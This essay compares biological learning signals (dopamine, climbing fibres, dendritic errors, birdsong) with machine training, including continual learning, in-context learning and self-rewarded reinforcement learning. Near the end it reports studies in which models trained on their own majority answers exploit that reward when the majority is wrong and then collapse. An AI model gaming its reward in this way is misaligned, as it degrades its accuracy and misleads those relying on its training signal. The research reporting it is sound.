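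Practice at seeing fine differences gives more mixed results. In a 1997 study, Michael Herzog and Manfred Fahle asked people to judge whether the lower of two short vertical lines was shifted to the left or right of the upper one. Feedback made improvement more reliable, while feedback unrelated to people's answers prevented it. It also helped to tell people only their percentage correct for a whole block of trials, a score that doesn't show which answers were wrong.

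The difficulty of a task may explain why only some people improve without feedback. Jiajuan Liu, Zhong-Lin Lu and Barbara Dosher trained people to judge the tilt of a pattern, and adjusted the task so that they got either 65 or 85 per cent of the answers right. With feedback, people improved at both levels, but without it they improved only at 85 per cent. This fits the experiment by Guggenmos and colleagues, whose participants improved without feedback while getting about 80 per cent of answers right.

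One explanation is that people without feedback learn from their own answers as if they were correct. Someone who is right 85 times out of 100 strengthens the right connections 85 times and the wrong ones 15 times, a net gain of 70. At 65 per cent correct, the net gain is only 30, which may be too little to show up in a few days of training. With feedback, all 100 trials could change connections in the right direction. Learning without feedback in this way would need only a Hebbian rule and answers that are usually right, although confidence could help by giving more weight to the better answers.

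If this is correct, a few easier examples should help people learn without feedback. Liu, Lu and Dosher tested this in 2012 by mixing easy trials with hard ones, and people did improve.

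## Whether error signals are found in the brain

A rat that learns a maze without food might be correcting its predictions or only strengthening associations, and its behaviour seldom shows which. Neuroscientists therefore look for error signals in the brain, then block them or induce them artificially to test whether they affect learning. The number of cells that share a signal also matters, because a single value sent to millions of connections does not specify which of them should change.

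### Dopamine and surprising rewards

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received fruit juice shortly after a cue. Early in training, the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, they briefly stopped firing when it was due. This pattern matches a reward prediction error, which is positive when a reward is better than expected, zero when it is as expected and negative when it is worse.

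Later experiments manipulated the signal. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts sugar water normally learns little about a second cue added to the first, because it already expects the sugar water. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2013 that rats did learn about the added cue if the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived. In 2016 Chun Yun Chang and colleagues briefly silenced dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived. The rats later responded less to the cue, as if the reward had been worse than expected.

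Dopamine reaches many cells at once, but it doesn't necessarily change all of their connections. Sho Yagishita and colleagues found in 2014 that dopamine strengthened connections in slices of mouse striatum only if it arrived roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the connection had been active. If 1,000 connections receive the same burst of dopamine but only 40 were active in the window before it, only those 40 get stronger. Some of them will have had nothing to do with the reward, so the animal needs many trials to separate them from the ones that did.

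Dopamine neurons also don't all carry the same signal. According to *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* (2019), neurons that project to the ventral striatum show the classic reward prediction error pattern, while some that project to the dorsomedial striatum respond more when a mouse chooses the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

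Some dopamine signals also concern events that have no value to the animal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release in rats that learned to predict neutral cues as well as rewards. In both recorded regions, dopamine also followed errors in predicting the neutral cues. Latent learning may therefore involve dopamine error signals, although this correlation does not show that the rats needed dopamine to learn.

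### An error about actions

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that seems unrelated to reward. Mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones. Water was available on one side if most of the tones were low, and on the other if most were high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, but did not respond significantly to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected.

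Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an action prediction error:

action prediction error = action taken − how strongly the situation predicted it

Suppose a mouse goes left after hearing low tones, and the tones had predicted this with a strength of 0.5, where 1 means certainty. The error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.6, so the error will be 0.4 if the mouse does the same thing next time. The formula does not include the water, so the link between low tones and going left gets stronger even if the water was on the right.

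The recordings fit this formula well. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the mice were making a familiar movement. When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice, the mice favoured that choice more and more as the session went on. The same stimulation had no effect when it came with the outcome. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply this region slowed learning and lowered the performance the mice reached.

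An animal with only action prediction errors to learn from could not learn the task. In a computer simulation, a learner with only these errors kept choosing at random, because it reinforced whatever it had just done. But a learner with both action and reward prediction errors learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. Once rewards have made a mouse right more often than wrong, repetition strengthens mostly correct choices. People without feedback may improve in a similar way, by learning from their own answers when most of those are right. The mouse experiments agree with the simulation. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum began to affect choices consistently only once mice were right more than 65 per cent of the time.

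The action prediction error is therefore an error signal that can improve performance without measuring it. However, dopamine in the same region also responds to threats such as loud noises. Greenstreet and colleagues saw these responses in the same mice and suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

### Other explanations of dopamine

An error has a sign, so it can determine whether a connection strengthens or weakens, while a learning rate only determines how much the connection changes. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine bursts set the learning rate. In their experiment, thirsty mice heard a tone and got sweetened water a second after it ended, regardless of what they did. The mice still learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it arrived.

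Across nine mice, those with larger dopamine responses to reward in the first 100 trials eventually took longer to collect the water (correlation 0.81). One might expect the opposite if dopamine bursts were errors that drove the mice's improvement. Coddington and colleagues reproduced the observed correlation with a model in which a dopamine-like signal scales each change. The model performed worse when they made the same signal carry the error instead.

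Their model still learns from an error, which is the difference between how quickly the mouse collected the water and how quickly it was expected to. Dopamine determines how much the mouse learns from that error. If the model is right, the brain must represent the error somewhere other than in the dopamine bursts.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, question the direction of the prediction. They trained mice to associate a tone with sugar water. Mice that had a minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that had ten minutes needed only 8.8. Both groups therefore needed about an hour and a half of training, and nine out of ten trials in the first group apparently added nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone differed by a similar ratio, appearing after 36 trials in the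 first group and 3.6 in the second.

Standard models of reward prediction error let the modeller choose the learning rate, so they could fit this result but did not predict it. Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which a reward makes the animal look back for what preceded it. Looking back from rewards can give a different answer from looking forward from cues. Suppose a tone sounds 20 times and water always follows, but water also arrives another 20 times without a tone. The probability of water after a tone is 100 per cent, but the probability that a tone came before the water is only 50 per cent.

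Researchers have tried to separate the two accounts by giving animals extra rewards. Qian and colleagues found that the animals' response to a cue weakened more when the extra rewards were unannounced than when a second cue preceded them, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may treat the two cues as alike. If so, when the extra rewards are cued, every reward still follows the same kind of cue, which would protect the original association even if the animals learn by looking back.

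These disputes are about what dopamine signals. Intervention experiments leave little doubt that dopamine affects learning, but when activating dopamine neurons increases learning, the activation could have raised either an error signal or the learning rate.

### Finches that practise alone

Young male zebra finches memorise an adult's song and then practise for weeks until their own resembles it, without any external reward such as food. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) argues that such a learner has to construct an internal reward function, presumably by comparing the song it hears itself sing with the one it memorised.

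In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues looked for an error signal in the brains of adult finches. As the finches sang, a computer sometimes played a sound over a particular syllable, so the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Dopamine neurons that supply Area X, the song-related part of the striatum, fired less after a distorted syllable. They fired more at exactly that point in the song when a distortion could have come but didn't. The size of the response depended on how often the distortions occurred, as it should if the neurons compare each syllable with what the bird expected.

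Because distorted sound is an artificial kind of mistake, Jonathan Kasdin and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in Area X of young finches as they learned to sing naturally. Dopamine rose after versions of a syllable that were closer to the bird's eventual adult song than its recent attempts had been, and fell after versions that were further from it. For example, if a bird's recent attempts averaged 60 per cent similarity to its adult version, an attempt at 65 per cent would raise dopamine. A week later, when the average had reached 75 per cent, the same attempt would lower it. The dopamine response to an attempt also helped predict how the song would change.

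The measure of quality in this study was an attributed score, because the researchers could calculate it only after the bird had grown up. The bird cannot have compared its attempts with a song it had not yet learned. It more likely compared them with its memory of the adult's song, which its own song came to resemble because the birds copy well. The dopamine signal is a strong candidate for a computed score. In 2018 Lei Xiao, Todd Roberts and colleagues used light to activate or inhibit dopamine inputs to Area X when a finch sang a syllable at a certain pitch. The finches gradually sang more of the versions paired with activation and fewer of those paired with inhibition.

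Depleting dopamine interferes with songbirds' ability to learn from their own mistakes. *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds* (2019) describes experiments on Bengalese finches that heard their own songs at the wrong pitch. Finches normally compensate by changing how they sing, but dopamine depletion disrupted this adjustment. The depletion also altered the birds' songs, and the study suggests that dopamine may affect effort as well as carry error signals.

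Dopamine in finches also seems to do more than evaluate syllables. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found bursts of dopamine at the start of song sequences, before the bird could have made a mistake. When they repeatedly inhibited dopamine signalling at those moments, the songs of adult birds slowly deteriorated. The bursts had moved from later parts of the sequence to its beginning as the song matured, which resembles the shift in monkeys from the juice to the cue that predicts it. But the move could also mean that dopamine helps the bird start a practised sequence.

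### Missing the target by correcting the wrong error

People also correct their movements without rewards. When someone wears glasses that shift everything to one side, they reach to the wrong place at first but improve within minutes. They may be learning from how far they miss the target, or from the difference between where they expected to see their hand and where they saw it. These two errors usually shrink together, so it is hard to tell from the improvement alone which one matters.

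Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer separated them in 2006. Participants moved a cursor toward one of several targets arranged in a circle, without seeing their hand. The researchers then rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. After two movements, the researchers explained the rotation and told some participants to aim at the neighbouring target, 45 degrees the other way. The cursor immediately hit the correct target.

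But as the participants kept following the instruction, they began to miss. Their movements drifted further and further in the direction that would have compensated for the rotation, although the strategy had already compensated for it. Someone who aims at the neighbouring target expects the cursor to go there, but sees it go 45 degrees to one side. A simple model of the drift assumes that the brain corrects 2 per cent of this mismatch after each movement, without changing the conscious aim.

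| Movements with the strategy | Distance from the target | Mismatch with the expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 45° |
| 10 | 8.2° | 36.8° |
| 20 | 15.0° | 30.0° |

If the brain had been learning from whether the cursor hit the target, it would have had no error to correct at the start and no reason to introduce one. The drift is therefore good evidence that part of the motor system learns from errors in predicting what the person will see, even when this makes the person worse at the task. A score based on distance from the target would show the participants getting worse, even though they were steadily reducing their prediction errors.

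Jordan Taylor and Richard Ivry found in 2011 that with more practice people adjusted their aim and reversed the drift, so a slower process that responds to missing the target can work alongside the automatic one. Hitting the target can also affect the automatic process. In 2019 Hyosub Kim and colleagues showed people a cursor that went the same distance off course whatever they did, and told them to ignore it. They adapted anyway, but less when the target was large enough for the cursor to hit it.

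The automatic correction seems to depend on the cerebellum. Taylor and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with cerebellar damage could use the aiming strategy and drifted much less than healthy people. They stayed closer to the target because their brains were worse at correcting the mismatch.

### Climbing fibres in the cerebellum

The anatomy of the cerebellum looks designed for error correction. Each Purkinje cell, the output cell of the cerebellar cortex, receives information about movements and sensations through tens of thousands of weak connections. It also receives one very powerful input, called a climbing fibre, which fires only about once a second. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito theorized that the climbing fibre changes whichever weak connections were active around the time it fired. Albus and Ito proposed that it weakens them, and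 later experiments found such weakening.

Researchers have both produced this signal artificially and blocked it. If a puff of air to the eye always follows a tone, a rabbit learns to blink at the tone. In 1986 Michael Mauk, Joseph Steinmetz and Richard Thompson replaced the puff with electrical stimulation of the region where climbing fibres begin, and the rabbits learned to respond to the tone. In 2002 Javier Medina, William Nores and Mauk reduced the excitation of this region in trained rabbits. Although the puffs continued, the rabbits gradually stopped blinking at the tone, as they would have if the puffs had stopped.

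Climbing fibres carry more specific signals than dopamine does, because each Purkinje cell has its own climbing fibre and different groups of cells receive different errors. David Herzfeld, Reza Shadmehr and colleagues showed in monkeys that groups of Purkinje cells differ in which direction of eye-movement error excites their climbing fibres most. This solves much of the credit-assignment problem, since cells that influence a movement can receive errors about that movement. But Purkinje cells are only a few steps from the muscles, and the arrangement may not work for deep networks, in which a connection affects behaviour only through many later cells. Besides movement errors, climbing fibres also respond to rewards and to cues that predict them.

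### Mismatches in the visual cortex

Some neurons in the cortex respond when what an animal sees does not match its movements, although the cortex has no obvious equivalent of the climbing fibre. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener let mice run through a virtual tunnel that moved past them at their running speed. When the tunnel stopped briefly while a mouse kept running, some neurons in its visual cortex responded strongly. They responded much less when the mouse watched a replay of the same stop. A neuron that subtracted the visual motion from the motion predicted by running would respond like this.

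The prediction behind these responses seems to be learned. Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Keller reported in 2017 that mice raised in a virtual world that moved independently of their running had weaker mismatch responses than mice whose world moved according to their running.

Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem objected in 2021 that a neuron might respond to the stop itself, because some visual neurons prefer slow or stationary patterns and running makes visual responses stronger. Keller's group answered with recordings in which the boost from running was too small to explain the mismatch responses. It is hard to identify an error signal from activity alone, since a neuron tuned to certain sights can fire at the same moments as one that calculates a difference.

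There is less evidence that mismatch responses guide learning. Rebecca Jordan and Keller found in 2023 that the locus coeruleus, a small region of the brainstem, also responds to mismatches and sends its signal across much of the cortex. Artificially activating this pathway made visual neurons adapt more to the visual motion that running produces. But a signal sent so widely could increase how much the cortex learns without determining whether each connection should strengthen or weaken.

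### Opposite signals for opposite neurons

To find out whether neurons get individual errors, a researcher has to know what each neuron ought to do, which is usually impossible. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes this as the main obstacle to testing the idea. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got round it by assigning the neurons their jobs. (The study later appeared in Nature.)

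In each mouse, they chose 8 or 10 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in the "plus" neurons turned a striped pattern on a screen toward horizontal, and activity in the "minus" neurons turned it back toward vertical. A mouse that got the pattern to horizontal within 28 seconds received sugar water. Over two weeks, the six mice got better at this, mostly by reducing the activity of their minus neurons.

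The researchers measured activity near each neuron's cell body and far out along its apical dendrite, which receives much of the input from other cortical areas. The two usually become active together, so the researchers checked whether the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than expected from the cell body's response. For example, if a cell-body response of 10 usually comes with a dendritic response of 8, a dendritic response of 9 is 1 above expectation.

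The dendrites of the two groups changed in opposite directions, whereas a single error broadcast to every neuron should have changed them in the same direction. When the pattern was turning toward horizontal, dendritic responses were relatively large in plus neurons and small in minus neurons, and the reverse was true when it was turning away. This happened in all six mice. Since plus neurons also tend to be more active when the pattern turns toward horizontal, Francioni and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations, and the difference remained.

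The signals were small and noisy. A computer program used the dendritic differences across all the recorded neurons to distinguish trials in which a mouse was about to succeed from those in which it was about to run out of time. Its accuracy was 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and rose to 63 per cent after the outcome.

The researchers tried to disrupt the signals by using light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite responses in the two groups disappeared, and a separate group of mice trained with the light on did not learn. The table gives the percentage of trials in which mice reached the target.

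| Training days | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 63 | 51 |
| 9 to 14 | 80 | 56 |

Neither figure with the light on differs significantly from chance. But besides removing a teaching signal, the light reduced the rate of activity at the cell body by nearly four-fifths. The researchers allowed for this by setting the target from activity recorded with the light on, so the mice could still reach it about half the time by chance. Even so, neurons that are mostly silent may learn poorly for other reasons. The experiment shows that learning needs something the light disrupted, but not whether it needs the opposite signals.

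Because the groups were assigned at random, this is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons can receive different errors according to their role in a task. It doesn't show that every neuron receives its own error, because two signals with opposite signs would be enough to produce the main result. Other neurons whose activity was correlated with one of the groups also showed that group's dendritic pattern. These neurons may have been receiving their share of the credit, or may just have shared inputs with the chosen neurons.

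### How a dendrite could hold an error

If a neuron used the same activity both to represent what is happening and to report a mistake, the cells it connects to could not tell the two apart. Apical dendrites might solve this problem by keeping the error signal in a separate part of the cell. This is plausible because *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026) found that a single input to a dendrite in a living mouse barely affects the cell body, though many inputs together do affect it. *Local processors* (2026) reviews how dendrites can also produce large electrical events of their own when inputs arrive close together in space and time.

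*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models, distinguishes explicit from implicit errors. An explicit error is a quantity in some part of the cell that a suitable probe could measure. In one family of models, the apical dendrite receives excitation from a higher area and inhibition from nearby cells that have learned to predict that excitation. If both are 7, they cancel. If a teacher or an unexpected event raises the excitation to 9, an error of 2 remains in the dendrite and changes the connections elsewhere on the cell.

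With an implicit error, no part of the cell carries the difference. Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn proposed a model of this kind in 2014, in which a dendrite learns to predict the firing of its own cell body. In simplified form,

change = η × (firing of the cell − firing predicted by the dendrite) × input

Suppose the dendrite's voltage predicts 10 spikes a second, but other inputs push the cell body to 12. A connection whose input fires at 5 spikes a second then strengthens in proportion to the difference times its input rate, 2 × 5 = 10, and an inactive connection does not change. This is the delta rule, with the cell's own firing rate as the target. The connection receives both the predicted and actual rates and responds to their difference, so a researcher could record from the whole cell and never find a signal equal to 2.

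If researchers find no neurons or dendrites in the cortex that carry errors, they will have ruled out only explicit errors, not implicit ones. The error is also implicit in O'Reilly's theory, where it is the change in a neuron's activity between prediction and outcome.

von Hünerbein and colleagues go further and argue that separate dendritic compartments are necessary for powerful local learning that doesn't require distinct phases of activity. They make a good case that a slow, widely broadcast chemical could not do the same job. But a brain might have phases, as in the theory of O'Reilly, and could then use the same part of the cell for both prediction and outcome.

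### Whether cortical synapses follow the errors

Even a perfect error signal in a dendrite might not change the dendrite's synapses. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals they recorded may help the brain control its activity from moment to moment rather than direct changes in synapses.

Their experiment does let us calculate how a gradient would change each connection. Suppose there are four plus neurons and four minus neurons, and the score is the average activity of the plus neurons minus that of the minus neurons. Raising a plus neuron's activity by 1 raises the score by ¼, and raising a minus neuron's activity by 1 lowers it by ¼. If another cell fires at a rate of 8 and connects to one neuron of each kind, the slope of the score with respect to connection strength is about ¼ × 8 = 2 for the plus neuron's connection and −2 for the minus neuron's. Following the gradient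 would therefore strengthen the first connection and weaken the second by the same amount. If the cell fired at a rate of 4, both connections would change half as much.

The recorded signals might not produce these changes. Francioni and colleagues found that the dendrites follow the direction in which the error is moving, not its size. A pattern 30 degrees from horizontal would produce opposite signals depending on whether it had just been at 40 degrees or at 20, although the mouse needs the same correction in both cases. Suppose that a relatively large dendritic response strengthens active connections and a small one weakens them. While the pattern turns toward horizontal, this rule helps because it strengthens the inputs to plus neurons. While the pattern turns away, it strengthens the inputs to minus neurons, which worsens performance. Synapses would need a more complicated rule to turn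 such signals into steady improvement.

Dendrites can influence how cortical connections change. The apical connections that Wright and colleagues tracked in mice strengthened along with their active neighbours even when the cell could not fire. O'Reilly reports recent evidence that large electrical events in the apical dendrites of some cortical neurons cause rapid learning over several seconds, as plateau potentials do in the hippocampus, although it is unclear what signal triggers these events in the cortex. In the experiment with 25 and 50 spikes a second, connections changed in both directions, but the cells had no task, so there was no gradient to compare the changes with.

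A decisive experiment would measure the error signal in a neuron's dendrite and the strength of particular connections to that neuron, before and after learning. The researchers would then reverse the neuron's role in the task, or the signal, and check whether the connections changed in the opposite direction and in proportion to their inputs. The design in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026) would make the prediction simpler. Mice bring a water port within reach by activating a single neuron in the motor cortex, while a microscope records hundreds of others, and the researchers choose a new neuron each session. Only that neuron moves the port, so gradient-based learning would strengthen its direct inputs in proportion to their activity. Predicting changes in connections further back would also require knowing how strongly each cell influences the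 chosen neuron through all the cells in between. The cortex has plausible error signals and synapses that can change in either direction, but no experiment has shown that the signals change those synapses as a gradient would predict.

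## What follows for comparing human learning with machine training

Some people argue that the brain must do something similar to gradient descent because gradient descent trains networks so well. Others argue that machines should learn without a loss function because children do. Whether such an argument works depends on which features of human and machine learning it relies on.

Engineers who train a large network choose one loss and calculate its slope with respect to every weight. Nobody has found anything like this in a brain. Brains have many different teaching signals, including reward prediction errors, action prediction errors and the movement errors that climbing fibres carry. Some connections also seem to change without any error signal. Most networks are trained before they are used, while animals learn as they act.

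### Models that stop learning when people use them

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that the weights of chat assistants never change during use. The host, Sonya Huang, suggests an exception, the model that completes code in the editor Cursor. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, agrees that its weights change. But as he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or even millions of users before each update, so no user can teach a personal copy something specific.

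According to Javed, the obstacle is that training a whole network on one new example damages what it learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a unit has two weights, 1 and 0. An old example with inputs 1 and 0 has a target of 1, which the unit gets right. A new example with inputs 1 and 2 has a target of 3, but the unit outputs 1. Gradient descent on the new example alone ends with weights of 1.4 and 0.8. The unit now gets the new example right, but its output for the old one has risen from 1 to 1.4.

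Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning rate and having the network learn these rates too. If the first weight in the example had a learning rate of zero, the second would rise to 1 and the unit would get both examples right. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network otherwise loses the variety it started with.

Adult brains can relearn even basic skills. Javed describes people who lost the sense of where their limbs are and could no longer walk. Over two or three years, they learned to walk again by watching their feet. This is a good reason to want machines that keep learning, but it doesn't show that brains learn without gradients. The delta rule can also keep learning for as long as it gets new examples. Training with a loss doesn't require a model to stop learning, and today's models stop because of how companies train and deploy them.

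### Learning within a prompt

People can still teach a model with fixed weights by putting information in its prompt. A model that reads three invented words and their meanings can use the words in a sentence. Engineers call this in-context learning. It counts as learning under a definition like that of De Houwer and colleagues, although its effects disappear when the conversation ends unless someone saves notes for the next one.

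It is unclear how models learn in context. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), Patel suggests that gradient descent gives a model the ability to learn in context, but that this learning works differently, just as evolution produced brains that learn in other ways. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, isn't so sure. He recalls a study of a network that learned to continue a series of number pairs lying on a line. The researchers found similarities to gradient descent inside the network. Karpathy thinks ordinary models may do something similar, but says that nobody knows.

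An example of such a task shows why it is hard to tell. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by a 4. If gradient descent starts with a weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the errors are 3 and 6. The first step then adds 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3 to the weight, and the prediction is 4 × 3 = 12.

A network could get the same answer by multiplying the new input by each earlier input, using the results to weight the earlier answers, and adding up:

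0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12

Hebbian learning with a teacher who sets the output to the correct value doesn't subtract an output from a target. Its first step is still the same as that of gradient descent, because the output in gradient descent starts at zero, so each error equals the target. The two methods differ only in later steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, both give a weight of 1.5 after one step, but a second step takes gradient descent to 2.25 and the Hebbian rule to 3.

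Patel also compares how much a model stores per token during training and when reading a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That works out to about 0.07 bits of weights per token. For each token in a prompt, the model keeps about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likens knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

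The comparison with working memory is helpful, but these numbers measure storage, so they don't show that a model learns millions of times more from a prompt than from its training. Similarly, a photograph of a page takes up far more space than the text on it but contains no more words.

### Whether animals have teachers

Sutton holds that supervised learning does not happen in nature, because it needs examples of the right output, and an animal's outputs are muscle movements, which nobody can specify for it. A teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but not how to move the tongue to say it. Javed adds that he would make a different sound if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does. Sutton considers school a recent exception that tells us little about learning in general, and points out that squirrels learn about the world without it.

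When Patel objected that children imitate adults, Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without an example to follow. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error learning and learning to predict.

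Part of a brain can learn from a target even though, as Sutton rightly says, no outside teacher supplies muscle commands. The target could be the song a young finch has memorised or, in Byrnes's theory, an innate alarm. In Sutton's own example of learning to predict, the target is whatever happens next.

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees with Sutton that animals don't do supervised learning in the strict sense. The nearest case he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to bring a spoon to the mouth, and he doubts that the child's brain trains even on that movement. But he rejects Sutton's picture of a learner that starts from almost nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to start with random muscle spasms and wait for rewards. Karpathy thinks evolution gave it most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun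 evolution, so they first train models to imitate internet text, which he calls "our crappy evolution".

In the interview, Patel replied that human DNA holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution must therefore have mainly given humans a way of learning, whereas a model's early training gives it knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but he thinks early training gives models both knowledge and general methods for solving problems, and that some of the knowledge gets in the way.

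Karpathy also said that humans hardly use reinforcement learning except for motor skills such as throwing. That is hard to accept for animals in general, because researchers have changed what rats and finches learn by switching dopamine neurons or their inputs on and off. But his claim is mainly about how people learn to solve problems, and these experiments, which involved sugar water and birdsong, are weaker evidence about that.

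In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel takes a position between the two. He argues that people neither copy the next word as a language model does nor seek a well-defined reward. In his view, no machine-learning method matches human learning exactly, and supervised learning may resemble cultural learning only as a plane resembles a bird. He also argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind, because next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with one-token episodes.

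This last claim is nearly right mathematically. Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 25 per cent and the next word is "cup". A reinforcement learner would guess a word and receive a reward of 1 if it was right. Averaged over many guesses, its update points in the same direction as the supervised update and is a quarter of the size. But if "cup" had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the reinforcement learner would need 10,000 guesses on average to get its first reward, while the supervised learner would be shown the right word immediately. The two methods lie on a continuum, as Patel says, but they can differ enormously in how much they learn from each example.

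### One reward against many predictions

Karpathy compares learning from a final reward to "sucking supervision through a straw". Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer. Training then strengthens every step in those three attempts, including wrong turns that the model later corrected. A person who solved the problem would think about which parts went well and which didn't.

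A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. If only 3 in 100 attempts succeed, each result carries about 0.19 bits on average, and if 1 in 1,000 succeeds, about 0.01, even though one attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A learner that gave "cup" a 25 per cent probability of being the next word gets two bits from seeing it. If it averages two bits per word, a text of 10,000 words supplies 20,000 bits.

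This helps to explain how animals can learn so much from so few rewards. They learn from everything they sense, as the rats did when they explored a maze without food. Sutton agrees that reward is too small a signal to learn everything from. His ideal learner has four parts, which choose actions, estimate how well things are going, work out what situation the learner is in, and predict what its actions will lead to. Rewards are a "small, crucial part" of what the last part learns from.

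But these bits measure surprise, not usefulness, and a gambler could need only one bit to know which slot machine to play. People also do more with a book than predict its words. Karpathy describes a book as a set of prompts for thinking and talking with friends, and says model training has no equivalent.

Predictions can also help a learner make more of a rare reward. A chess player who predicts a better chance of winning after taking a piece can learn from that change long before the game ends. When Patel asked how this could work for someone whose company succeeds only after ten years, Sutton similarly answered that signs of progress reward the steps along the way. Karpathy doesn't find this compelling. One difficulty is that a first-time founder has no finished companies from which to learn what counts as progress, whereas a chess player can learn what a captured piece is worth from many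 finished games. The founder's sense of progress has to come from elsewhere, such as other people's experience.

### Models that reward themselves

Models can also learn without an outside reward, at least for a while. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used a model's own certainty as its only reward, calculated without reference to the correct answer. At each word, the certainty score is lowest when all possible words are equally likely. With a four-word vocabulary, equal probabilities score 0, probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score about 0.43, and probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent score about 2.07.

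The model wrote seven solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Training made solutions with above-average certainty more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. Comparing certainty with the average resembles the use of expected confidence in the learning rule of Guggenmos and colleagues.

The table gives the percentage of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly after different kinds of training, all on the same mathematics problems.

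| Source of reward | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| The model's most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| The model's certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Certainty did almost as well as correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which the model had not practised.

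In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 64 times and gave a reward of 1 to each answer that matched the most common one. A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on a set of competition problems, although it trained on those same problems without seeing the correct answers. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

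A model can even become more accurate than the majority votes it started with. This should hardly ever happen if training only moved its answer to each question toward the first majority answer. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes themselves improve during training. This suggests that practice on some questions changes the answers to others, as when a student learns a method on one problem and uses it to correct a mistake on the next.

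But practice can also spread mistakes. Several studies have found that models trained this way improve and then collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) analysed how models exploit the reward when the majority answer is wrong, according to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026). *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all majority answers with training that left out the wrong ones. When all were included, performance rose and then fell rapidly as the majority answers became less accurate. Leaving out the wrong answers kept training stable, which is good evidence that they caused the decline. But the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the wrong ones.

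Other work has looked for conditions under which the method is safe:

- In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable with majority voting, and it still collapsed after about 200 steps when certainty was the reward.
- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found certainty stable but hardly useful. With majority voting and several other rewards, more attempts per problem made the collapse come sooner.
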